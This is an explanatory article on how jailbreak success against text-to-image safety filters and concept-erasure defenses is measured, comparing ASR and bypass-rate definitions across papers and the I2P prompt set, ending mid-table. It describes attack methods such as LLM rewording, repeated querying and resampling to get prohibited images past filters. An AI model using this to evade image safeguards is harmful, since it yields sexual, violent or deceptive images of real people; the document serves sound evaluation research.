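# Measuring jailbreak success against text-to-image safety defenses

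## How text-to-image systems block harmful images

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, and ChatGPT's image generator, which runs only on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Developers build defenses to stop their systems from producing the kinds of pictures they forbid, including sexual images, gore, hateful material and deceptive pictures of real people. Some users try to get those pictures anyway. An adversarial prompt is a prompt altered to make a defended system produce content its owner wants it to withhold, and the attempt is called a jailbreak.

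Researchers usually test the defenses by running a batch of adversarial prompts through a system and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts that get through every defense and yield an image judged harmful. If the ASR is 5%, the other 95% of prompts can fail for different reasons, and the possible reasons depend on where the defense sits in the image generation process.

### From prompt to picture

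Most of the systems that researchers attack are diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to predict cleaner versions of images that have had random noise added. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until an image is left.

Doing this on full-size images is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran the process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and Stable Diffusion grew out of this design. A prompt passes through it in three steps:

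1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the embedding. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to a picture and to a text that describes it.
2. A denoiser starts from a random latent and removes some of the noise at each pass. Layers known as cross-attention feed the embedding into every pass, which is how the words steer the picture.
3. A decoder turns the final latent into pixels, once, at the end.

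The embedding of prompt $p$ is $\tau(p)$, and the initial noise is $z_T$, where $T$ is the number of denoising passes. The denoiser computes $z_{t-1}$ from $z_t$ and $\tau(p)$ for $t = T, \dots, 1$, and the decoder turns $z_0$ into the image. Rombach and colleagues give 25 to 1,000 passes for earlier models that worked directly on pixels. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attacks SDXL-Turbo, which needs four.

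A defense that runs before the denoiser can inspect only the text or its embedding. A check on the finished picture has to wait for the decoder, and by then the system has done all the computation needed to generate the picture. The ability to draw a nude body is stored in the model's weights, so a developer has to change the weights to remove it. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a prompt that produces a harmless picture on the first try may produce a harmful one on the second.

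Not all commercial systems follow this outline internally. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation embedded in the GPT-4o model, a change from its earlier DALL·E 3 series. Outsiders know little about the internals of such systems, but a company can still check their inputs and outputs.

### Three places to put a defense

Take the prompt "a nude man" and a system whose owner does not allow nudity.

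A prompt filter can refuse a request before the denoiser starts generating an image. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which refuses prompts that contain words from a list of banned ones. Other prompt filters are trained classifiers that score the meaning of the whole prompt, so they can sometimes catch harmful requests that contain no banned words.

If the prompt gets through and the model draws the nude man, an image filter inspects the finished picture and may withhold it. Stable Diffusion comes with such a filter, which compares the CLIP embedding of the picture with the embeddings of a fixed set of unsafe concepts, according to *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of excessive refusals. The choice of concepts strongly affects which images the filter blocks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports an early finding by Rando and colleagues that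 this filter mainly targets sexual content and ignores bloody or disturbing scenes. It would therefore probably block the nude man but allow a picture of a massacre.

The remaining option is an alignment-based defense, which changes the model so that it draws something else. *Patronus* (2025) gives the example of fine-tuning a model on corrected samples so that it treats a request for "a nude man" as one for "a man". SafeGen, another such defense, makes the model return a mosaic. Jiang and colleagues point out that a system with only an alignment-based defense always returns an image. A tester therefore has no refusals to count and has to look at the image to find out whether the defense worked.

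Developers can block harmful images in several ways. They can retrain the model on data with unsafe images filtered out, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.1. They can use concept erasure, which fine-tunes an existing model to remove its ability to draw a specific concept, such as nudity. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and steer each denoising step away from unsafe concepts, as Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) does.

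Researchers disagree about how to classify SLD. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) groups it with internal defenses such as fine-tuning. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) groups it with filters, as safety added outside the model, because anyone with the code and weights can delete the extra term and run the original sampler. The second grouping is more useful for judging what protection remains after a public release, but the first is more useful for counting outcomes, since SLD, like concept erasure, returns a changed picture and never a refusal.

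Deployed products usually combine several of these defenses. Of the systems that *OVERT* compares, DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 3 have both text and image filters, while FLUX1.1-Pro relies on a check of the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes more layers. A language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it. A second model, which handles both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the generator, including any uploaded images, and checks the output before the user sees it. OpenAI also filters its training data. Outsiders can only test ChatGPT with all of these layers in place and cannot switch one off to see what the others do.

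### The pipeline in symbols

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for attacks on image generators, write a defended system as a triple $S = (C_p, D, C_i)$:

- $C_p$ is the prompt checker (a prompt filter). $C_p(p) = 1$ means that prompt $p$ may proceed, and $C_p(p) = 0$ means that the system blocks it.
- $D$ is the diffusion model, which turns an admitted prompt into an image $D(p)$.
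- $C_i$ is the image checker (an image filter). $C_i(D(p)) = 1$ means that the system releases the image, and 0 that it withholds it.

The system as a whole lets a prompt through when both checkers do:

$$C(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_p(p) = 1 \text{ and } C_i(D(p)) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The test uses two more functions that are not part of the system. The judge returns 1 if a released image is harmful, whereas the checkers return 1 for safe. The other function scores how well the image matches the original prohibited request. Jin and colleagues call it an alignment checker because it measures agreement between a text and a picture, which is unrelated to alignment-based defenses.

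The triple $(C_p, D, C_i)$ has no separate symbol for a model altered for safety. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prime for this. In its notation, a filter returns either nothing or the model's image $M(x)$, whereas an internal defense returns $M'(x)$, the output of an altered model. With the same prime, a system with an alignment-based defense is $(C_p, D', C_i)$, where $D'$ is the altered version of $D$.

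If the system consists of $D'$ alone, with no filters, it never blocks a prompt, so $C(p) = 1$ for every prompt. The bypass rate, the share of tested prompts that the system does not block, is then 100% however well the defense works. The bypass rate can therefore describe a filter but gives no information about concept erasure.

### Five outcomes

An attacker who submits a prompt can get one of five results. A dash marks a value that does not exist or that the attacker cannot compute because they have no image.

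| Outcome | What comes back | $C_p$ | $C_i$ | Judge | Matches the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message or an error | 0 | – | – | – |
| Withheld image | No picture, or a blank one | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Sanitized image | A harmless picture | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Harmful but off-topic image | A prohibited picture of something else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful image as intended | The picture the attacker wanted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

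The table is written from the point of view of someone who can see inside the system. From outside, several rows run together.

Refusals and withheld images are hard to tell apart on a commercial service, and Zhang and colleagues record both as "None". *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026), a study of commercial systems, found a visible difference in some cases. Some requests failed before image generation started, while others were rejected at the end of it. Resending the same request unchanged sometimes produced the image. The study suggests that randomness in the sampling, an output filter or both could explain this, but that outside observation cannot determine which. This makes successes harder to count, because a prompt that failed once may succeed on another attempt.

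Systems built on a chat model can also refuse in words. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, calls these model-level refusals and separates them from system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing. Its evaluators identified model-level refusals by searching the first 20 characters of each answer for stock phrases of apology or inability. They also separated refusals from harmless pictures. GPT-5 had a higher share of harmless outcomes than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and most of GPT-5's harmless outcomes were refusals.

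An image in the sanitized row may be harmless because the altered model suppressed the harmful content, or only because the adversarial prompt no longer conveyed the request. Jin and colleagues ran an attack called PGJ against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a prompt filter and an image filter but no concept erasure. Of the adversarial prompts, 51.75% passed both filters, but only 5.75% produced an image that the judge called harmful. So nearly half of all the prompts produced a released image that the judge considered harmless, even though the model had no alignment-based defense. This must also happen to some extent when the model does have such a defense, so a tester who lacks the unaltered model for comparison will overestimate the defense's effect.

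OpenAI's figures for its Images 2.5 release show that similar rates of unsafe output can come with very different rates of blocking. The company sorted the results of its own adversarial test prompts into safe images, blocked generations and unsafe images shown to the user. For one of the two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the unsafe share was 0.52% for sexual prompts and 0.35% for political ones. But the safety stack blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and only 9.2% of the political ones; 90.4% of the political prompts produced an image that the evaluation counted as safe. The results don't show which layer did the blocking or whether an unsafe image was the one the prompt had asked for.

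The distinction between the bottom two rows of the table depends partly on the user's purpose. A person who asks for a violent scene and receives a sexual one has not got what they wanted, but the system has still released a prohibited image. Whether this counts as a success depends on the definition of ASR.

### What the attacker can reach

Attacks also differ in how much of the target they need. The literature uses three levels:

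- **White-box**: the attacker has the weights and can compute anything the model computes.
- **Black-box**: the attacker can only send prompts and look at what comes back. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' set-up knows neither the model nor the type of defense, and receives either an image or a notice that the prompt is not permitted.
- **No-box**: the attacker has no contact with the target while preparing the prompts. Jiang and colleagues use this term for attacks that work on a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker does hold, in the hope that the resulting prompts also work on the target.

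A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model's weights, can do much more than write adversarial prompts. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can simply delete an image filter. *OPSD-Erase* makes this point about every safety measure outside the weights, and *Patronus* argues that no existing defense, including those based on alignment, holds up against a white-box attacker. When researchers attach filters to an open model and report an ASR, the figure is therefore best read as an estimate for a hosted service with the same parts, where the owner controls the filters.

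Six attacks recur in the published results. SneakyPrompt repeatedly queries the target to try to get a request past filters without changing its meaning. DACA and PGJ, which Jin and colleagues also class as black-box, use language models to reword requests for the same purpose. MJA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, also needs only queries, but it is meant for defenses of unknown type, whether filters or altered models. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion both work from a text encoder. Ring-A-Bell is meant to bring back a concept that developers have erased from a model, and MMA-Diffusion is meant to get prohibited content past a system's safety mechanisms.

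Papers disagree about how much access to the target Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion require. Jin and colleagues list both attacks as white-box in their experiments, although they describe Ring-A-Bell as model-agnostic earlier in the paper. Jiang and colleagues call both no-box. The labels probably differ because each attack needs access to the internals of a text encoder, but not necessarily the target's. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, so an attacker who uses it against Stable Diffusion is working with part of the target. If the target's encoder is different or secret, the same procedure is a transfer attack, in which prompts made against one model are tried on another. A result for either attack is hard to interpret without knowing which encoder the researchers used and whether the target shared it.

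## How attack success rate is defined and counted

An attack success rate depends on which outcomes count as successes and what number they are divided by. Papers differ on both, often while using the same name for the rate, and these differences can change the result severalfold.

### Bypass rate and attack success rate

Suppose a tester submits $n$ adversarial prompts $p_1, \dots, p_n$. As before, $C(p_k) = 1$ means that the system released the image $D(p_k)$, and the judge $J$ returns 1 if that image is harmful. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then:

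$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[C(p_k) = 1]$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[C(p_k) = 1]\cdot J(D(p_k))$$

The bypass rate counts the bottom three of the five outcomes in the earlier table, and the ASR counts the bottom two. Both divide by all $n$ prompts, so the ASR cannot exceed the bypass rate. Zhang and colleagues define their measures this way, and their results show how far the two can differ even with a single filter. When they attached an image classifier to Stable Diffusion 1.4, nearly all of DACA's prompts got past it, but a detector found harmful content in only 71% of cases.

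The ASR doesn't show where the failed prompts failed. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, which introduces a black-box attack of the same name, split it into two steps. If $n_{\text{text}}$ prompts pass the text filter, and $n_{\text{harm}}$ of those go on to produce a harmful image that also passes the image filter, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n} \times \frac{n_{\text{harm}}}{n_{\text{text}}}$$

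The first factor is the pass rate of the text filter. The second is the success rate at the image stage among prompts that passed the text filter. This second rate counts only passes where a separate detector also classifies the image as unsafe.

Zheng and colleagues define an attack's overall success rate as the share of its prompts that pass the text filter multiplied by the share of those that succeed at the image stage. In their test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with eight images per prompt, these rates were 94.25% and 46.65% for JANUS. Their product is 44.0%, close to the reported 43.15%. For QFA, a rival attack, the rates were 37.00% and 28.65%, which multiply to 10.6%, but the paper reports 25.30%. At least one of the three QFA figures must be wrong or come from a different set of prompts. This discrepancy affects the paper's headline comparison, which is between JANUS and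 QFA. Going by the products, the second-best attack would be PGJ at 13.5%, and JANUS's lead would be larger than the paper reports.

### The original measure

Much of this practice goes back to *SneakyPrompt* (2023), which introduced the attack of that name. *SneakyPrompt* reported a "bypass rate", but counted a prompt only if it got past the filter and the image kept the prohibited meaning of the original request. In the terms used here, that is closer to an ASR. Later papers used the same name without the requirement about the image. Jiang and colleagues define the bypass rate as the share of test prompts that get past the filter, and Jin and colleagues also disregard the image's content. Bypass rates from 2023 and 2025 may therefore measure different things.

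*SneakyPrompt* also gives a puzzling denominator for its bypass rate, the total number of queries. It reports a 100% bypass rate against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, but an average of 9.51 queries to find each adversarial prompt. If every query counted, the rate could not be much above 1 in 9.5, or about 11%. The denominator was most likely the 200 prohibited requests the authors started from.

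*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same ambiguity in tests of language models. "Attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but most studies measure the share of goals that the attacker reaches. A goal is a harmful request, and the attacker may get many tries at it. A tester can therefore raise the rate by making a goal easier to reach, without changing the attack or the system.

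Image studies also differ in whether they count success per prompt variant or per request. Zheng and colleagues made ten adversarial variants of each of 200 target requests and defined their rates over the variants. Counting a request as successful if any of its ten variants worked would have given an equal or higher rate, and probably a much higher one.

### One test counted in several ways

Jin and colleagues ran five attacks against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same 400 prohibited requests. GPT-4o-mini served as the prompt filter, a smaller classifier as the image filter, and GPT-4o as the judge. Human annotators then checked the harmful images. The paper gives percentages; in counts, they are:

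| Attack | Prompts tested | Not blocked | Judged harmful | Confirmed by people | Judged harmful, as a share of those not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 400 | 228 | 33 | 32 | 14.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 400 | 28 | 28 | 27 | 100% |
| PGJ | 400 | 207 | 23 | 22 | 11.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 400 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 100% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 400 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The same DACA run could be reported as a success rate of 57% (228 of 400 prompts not blocked), 8.25% (33 of 400 led to images judged harmful), 8% (32 of 400 confirmed by people) or 14.5% (33 of the 228 that got through). The 57% measures how often an adversarial prompt gets past the two filters. The 8.25% measures how often an adversarial prompt leads to a harmful image, which is what most readers would take "attack success" to mean.

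The 14.5% is the easiest to misread because its denominator depends on how many prompts the filter lets through. Ring-A-Bell scores 100% on this measure, though only two of its 400 prompts got through. If a filter blocked more harmless attempts but missed the same harmful ones, the rate would rise even though no more harmful images got through.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on what is counted. PGJ got about seven times as many prompts through as SneakyPrompt, but produced fewer harmful images.

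That comparison may not be sound, though. On all seven models in the paper's results, the number of prompts not blocked equals the number judged harmful for SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, but never for DACA or PGJ. Every image that the first three attacks got past the filters may have been harmful. Or the benchmark may have recorded a bypass for these attacks only when the whole attack succeeded, in which case their bypass rates are too low to compare with DACA's 57%. The paper's discussion of the results doesn't mention the pattern.

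### Whether the image has to match the request

In their formal definition, Jin and colleagues require more for a success than their reported ASR does. The prompt has to pass both filters, the image has to be harmful, and the image has to match the original prohibited request. With $r_k$ for the original request behind prompt $p_k$, $\text{Align}$ for the function that scores the match, and $\delta$ for a minimum score, the strict version is

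$$\text{ASR}_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[C(p_k) = 1]\cdot J(D(p_k))\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{Align}(r_k, D(p_k)) \ge \delta]$$

As written, the paper's criterion requires a matching score of exactly 1, but the function can return any value from 0 to 1, so in practice a tester needs a cut-off. The paper's reported attack success rate leaves out the matching score, so a harmful but off-topic image counts as a success.

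The benchmark gives a separate alignment score, defined as the proportion of generated images that match the request. DACA's score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 30%. But some of the scores can't be proportions. On Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, Ring-A-Bell got three prompts through and has an alignment score of 46.67%. With one image per prompt, three images can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The score looks more like an average of marks out of ten, since 14 points out of 30 is 46.67%. Either way, it doesn't show how many of DACA's 33 harmful images were the ones requested, so DACA's strict ASR could be anywhere from 0% to 8.25%.

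The ASR in the other two papers also leaves out part of the definition of success. Zhang and colleagues define a jailbreak as an unblocked image that is similar enough to the sensitive request, but their reported ASR depends only on whether a detector or a multimodal model finds the image harmful. Zheng and colleagues list evasion, similarity and harmfulness as conditions, but their ASR counts only evasion and harmfulness, and they report average similarity separately. Leaving out similarity suits a measure of what a system releases, but it overstates how often attackers get the image they want.

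Studies that require the image to match the original request usually rely on CLIP. They compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the request, and require it to exceed a threshold. *SneakyPrompt* set the threshold at 0.26, and Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both adopted the same value inside their attacks.

The usable range of similarity thresholds is narrow. In *SneakyPrompt*, images that Stable Diffusion generated from the original requests without its filter had an average similarity of 0.298 to those requests. Images from the adversarial prompts averaged 0.267 to 0.289, depending on the filter. A threshold of 0.30 would therefore reject the typical image that the unfiltered model generates from the request itself.

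A threshold like this can screen out pictures of something else entirely. It is bad at telling whether a picture on the right subject is harmful. Zheng and colleagues point out that a picture of a clothed person can still score highly against "a nude person", because CLIP responds mostly to the general subject. A picture that a defense has successfully made harmless could then pass the threshold, and a study that used CLIP alone would count it as a success. The threshold needs a separate judge of harmfulness beside it. (Judges make mistakes of their own, which a later section covers.)

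Many attacks also use the threshold as a stopping rule, trying prompts until the similarity is high enough. The threshold can then affect the number of queries much more than it affects the reported ASR. When Zhang and colleagues raised theirs from 0.22 to 0.30, the average number of queries doubled from 6 to 12, but the ASR stayed between 75% and 78% according to the detector and between 78% and 81% according to a multimodal model.

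Several papers also report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the distributions of two sets of images. A low FID between the attack's images and those the unprotected model generates from the original requests suggests that the attack preserved the requests' meaning overall. FID can't be used to calculate the ASR because it describes whole sets of images and doesn't identify which prompts succeeded.

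### Defenses that never block

The bypass rate is always 100% for concept erasure and other alignment-based defenses, but the ASR formula still works. Its first factor drops out, leaving the share of prompts whose image the judge calls harmful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} J(D'(p_k))$$

where $D'$ is again the altered model. Zhang and colleagues take this route. They report a bypass rate and an ASR for filters, and only the ASR for internal defenses.

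Jiang and colleagues chose differently for PromptTune, their attack that uses a language model to rewrite prompts. They report the bypass rate for filters and the average CLIP similarity for alignment-based defenses. With 100 requests from one dataset, their results for the unaltered requests and for the basic version of the attack were:

| Defense | Type | Measure | Unaltered requests | PromptTune |
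|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword match | Prompt filter | Bypass rate | 0.310 | 0.900 |
| Image embedding | Image filter | Bypass rate | 0.180 | 0.590 |
| MACE | Concept erasure | Average CLIP similarity | 0.231 | 0.222 |
| SafeGen | Alignment-based | Average CLIP similarity | 0.224 | 0.236 |

The keyword filter's 0.900 is a share of prompts, while MACE's 0.222 is an average cosine. Although all the numbers in the column lie between 0 and 1, these two can't be compared to conclude that MACE stops far more than the filter does. The table doesn't show how many images MACE failed to sanitize.

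An average similarity can't be converted into a success rate. If all 100 images had a similarity of 0.222, none would reach the 0.26 threshold. If 30 images had 0.280 and the other 70 had 0.197, the average would be the same, but 30 would reach it. Jiang and colleagues could have reported the number above the threshold, because they already used that rule to label prompts as successful when they collected training data for the attack. Results for both types of defense would then have been counted in prompts, although the count would still have depended on CLIP, which is weak at recognizing harm.

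*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024), which introduces the JailFuzzer attack, reports a bypass rate even for defenses that are not filters. If a defense never blocks anything, the bypass rate is informative only if it also accounts for what the image shows, as in the original SneakyPrompt definition. Readers need to know which definition a paper uses before comparing its bypass rate with another paper's.

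### Several images from one prompt

A prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try, so some studies generate $N$ images from each prompt and count the prompt as successful if at least one image is harmful and gets past the defense. ASR-N is the share of prompts that succeed under this rule.

Say that each image from a given prompt has probability $q$ of being a success. All $N$ images fail with probability $(1-q)^N$, so

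$$P(\text{at least one success in } N) = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

With $q = 10\%$, the result is 34% for $N = 4$ and 57% for $N = 8$, even though the attack, defense and prompts are the same as in a test with a reported rate of 10%.

The formula assumes that the images are independent of each other, which is reasonable when the system draws new noise each time. It would fail on a service that suspended users after a few blocked requests. To apply it to the ASR of a whole test, one also has to assume that $q$ is the same for every prompt, and this is usually false. If prompt $k$ has its own probability $q_k$, the expected rate is

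$$\text{ASR-}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1-q_k)^N\right] \le 1 - (1-\bar{q})^N$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the $q_k$. The inequality holds because each extra try adds less than the one before it, so tries spent on a prompt that already succeeds often are mostly wasted. Three sets of prompts with the same average of 10% show how much this matters:

| Prompts | ASR-1 | ASR-4 | ASR-8 |
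|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 10% of the time | 10% | 34% | 57% |
| Half succeed 20% of the time, half never | 10% | 30% | 42% |
| One in ten always succeeds, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

JANUS's results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo resemble the second row. The ASR-1 is 12.40%, so the simple formula would predict about 41% for four images and 65% for eight. Zheng and colleagues measured 30.80% and 43.15%. The text filter explains a little of the shortfall, since it presumably gives the same verdict on a prompt every time, so new noise doesn't help a prompt it blocks. But the shortfall is just as clear among the prompts that passed the text filter. Their success rate with one image was 17.30%, which would predict 78% with eight, but the measured rate was 46.65%. Some prompts evidently have a good chance of success on each image, while many others have almost none.

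Converting a published ASR-1 into an ASR-8, or the reverse, therefore requires results for individual prompts. The formula gives only an upper bound. Sometimes an ASR-1 isn't available. Midjourney returns at least four images per request, so Zheng and colleagues could report only ASR-4 and ASR-8 for it.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a flawed comparison between language-model attacks in which one method was allowed more responses per request than the other. The study had reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for the established method GCG. But it scored its own method on the best of 392 responses to each request, and GCG on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

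They then ran an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, using 100 harmful requests and 49 responses for each setting of the sampler. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% for most settings, but the success rate of the best of 49 rose as the settings made the responses more random, because more requests went from no chance of success to a small one. Someone looking only at the best of 49 would have concluded that randomness weakened the models' defenses.

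They suggest comparing any attack scored over many tries with simply repeating the original request. When they ran this control on Llama 2 7B Chat, repeating each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times had a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with around 50 tries, though with a different judge. The equivalent for images would be to generate $N$ images from each unaltered request, so that the no-attack baseline has as many tries as the attack.

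### Tries spent finding the prompt

The $N$ in ASR-N counts images generated to score a finished prompt. Attacks such as SneakyPrompt and MJA also query the system while searching for a prompt that works, and each of those queries is another chance to succeed. SneakyPrompt's default limit was 60 queries per request. If each query had an independent 10% chance of producing a harmful image that got through, a 60-query search would find one 99.8% of the time. If the tester then scored the image that ended the search, the attack would appear to succeed almost every time.

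*SneakyPrompt* reports two rates. The one-time rate scores the result of the search itself, and the re-use rate scores the prompts it found when they are submitted again with new random noise. Against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, SneakyPrompt fell from 100% one-time to 69.35% on re-use. Three older text-altering methods fell further: TextBugger from 100% to 38.65%, TextFooler from 99.20% to 29.01%, and BAE from 93.57% to 26.85%. The four attacks have similar one-time rates, but SneakyPrompt's re-use rate is far higher, which suggests that many of the older methods' successes came from a lucky image rather than a reliable prompt.

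The noise doesn't affect filters that read only the text, so a prompt that passed once passes again. The re-use rate was 100% for both text filters in the study, although the one-time rate for one of them was just 78.84%. The re-use rate can be higher than the one-time rate only if it leaves out the requests for which the search found nothing, so the two rates have different denominators. DALL·E 2 had a similar gap, with a one-time rate of 57.15% and a re-use rate of 100%. The re-use rate alone would wrongly suggest that the attack always worked. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* kept the two rates and found a similar split for JailFuzzer, with 100% re-use against text filters and around 50% against filters that look at the image.

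A larger search budget raises the reported success rate. Zhang and colleagues varied how many candidate prompts MJA tries before it starts predicting which will work. With an average of 7 queries per success the ASR was 73%, and with 12 it was 80%. Trying the candidates one after another without any prediction took 19 queries and reached 81%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues let PromptTune write several adversarial prompts for each request and counted the request as a bypass if any of them got past a text filter. The rate was 71% with one prompt, 83% with two, 92% with four and 98% with ten. (Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same test with one prompt gives 83%, so the starting point is uncertain.)

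Average query counts can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues define theirs as the number of queries needed to obtain a successful prompt. This excludes requests on which the attack failed, so an attack that succeeds only on easy requests will appear to need few queries. SneakyPrompt's average of 24.49 queries on DALL·E 2 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes queries spent on the roughly 43% of requests where the attack failed. A cleaner comparison would give every attack the same total number of queries per request and score the resulting prompts on new images.

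### Sampling error

Even with the counting rule settled, an ASR is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If $s$ of $n$ prompts succeed and $\hat{a} = s/n$, a common choice for the 95% confidence interval is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{a} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For DACA's 33 successes in 400 prompts, the interval runs from roughly 6% to 11%. Smaller tests are much less precise. With 35 successes in 95 prompts, the estimate is 37% and the interval is roughly 28% to 47%. Zhang and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 with 40 requests, ten for each type of content. A 50% success rate on 40 requests would have an interval of about 35% to 65%, and the interval for a single type, with only ten requests, would be too wide to be of much use.

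A measured success rate of zero also has an uncertainty interval. Human annotators confirmed none of Ring-A-Bell's images in the 400-prompt test above, but this result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

Estimating the difference between two attacks precisely takes more data than estimating a single rate. DACA's ASR was 8.25% and SneakyPrompt's was 7.00%, a gap of five prompts. If the two runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −2.4 to +4.9 percentage points, so the test doesn't show which attack is stronger. Because both attacks started from the same 400 requests, comparing them request by request could be more precise, but that would require the individual results, not just the totals.

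These intervals treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population of similar prompts. They do not correct for systematic errors by the judge or for comparing an ASR-1 with an ASR-8. Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with such validity problems, and note that a difference between two rates can be statistically significant even when the rates measure different quantities.

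The intervals also assume that each prompt's outcome is independent. JANUS's 2,000 adversarial prompts came from 200 requests, and the ten variants of a request will tend to succeed or fail together. If all 2,000 outcomes were independent, the reported 43.15% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. If the ten variants of each request always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 200 observations, and the margin would be about 7 points.

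## Which prompts are used in the tests

An ASR is an average over a set of prompts. Some prompts produce a harmless image even with no defense in place, and others produce a harmful one almost every time. A tester can therefore change the ASR a great deal by choosing different prompts, even with the same attack and defense.

### The I2P prompts

Many studies take some or all of their prompts from a public set called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced both I2P and SLD in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They collected the prompts from Lexica, a website that stores pictures made with Stable Diffusion along with their prompts. They searched it for 26 keywords and phrases from seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took the prompts of the top 250 images for each keyword, and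 removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

Lexica's search uses CLIP to match the keyword to images, so a prompt could enter the set because of how its image looked, regardless of its wording. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, which suited Schramowski and colleagues' aim of showing that ordinary-looking prompts can produce offensive images. They generated ten images from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their classifiers flagged 39% of them. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content.

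Later researchers mostly use I2P for a different purpose, as a list of prohibited requests to defend against or attack. It is convenient because it is free, comes from real users, records the settings needed to regenerate each picture, and has years of earlier results for comparison. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a defense on 1,400 I2P prompts, tests it on 647 others, and then applies four attacks to those 647. Because both sets of prompts come from the same website and the same keywords, the test shows little about how the defense would handle requests written in another style.

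Jin and colleagues had people relabel the whole set, with very different results:

| Category | Original labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 17.7% | 2.6% |
| Shocking | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| Violence | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Illegal activity | 13.4% | 4.4% |
| Harassment | 13.3% | 0.1% |
| Hate | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Disinformation | 0% | 10.2% |
| Copyright | 0% | 35.1% |
| Safe or irrelevant | 0% | 36.3% |

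(The original labels don't add up to 100%, probably because the new scheme has no category for self-harm. The new one also has a category for abuse, with three prompts.)

Only 122 of the 4,703 prompts kept a sexual label, although researchers most often use I2P to test sexual content. The relabeling may overstate the problem somewhat. The human counts add up to exactly 4,703, so each prompt seems to have received a single label, and a prompt for a copyrighted character in a bloody scene could count as only one of the two. The annotators also seem to have judged the prompts, whereas the original categories came from searching for pictures. A prompt with harmless wording can still produce a nude image, which was the original paper's point. But a jailbreak test needs a prohibited request that the attack tries to get past the defense, and many I2P prompts don't contain one.

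Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they prepared requests for MJA. In a random sample of 100 I2P prompts per category, only 44% explicitly contained sensitive content. They picked 100 clearer prompts per category from the set by hand.

### Prompt effectiveness

Prompt effectiveness is the share of images that turn out harmful when there is no attack and no defense. In the same notation as before, with $r_k$ for the unaltered request,

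$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} J(D(r_k))$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several prompt sets this way in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. They generated one image per prompt with each of eight open models, using only the four types of content that all the sets cover: pornography, violence, disturbing images and illegal activity.

| Prompt set | Average effectiveness | Lowest of the eight models | Highest of the eight models |
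|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 0.320 | 0.224 | 0.574 |
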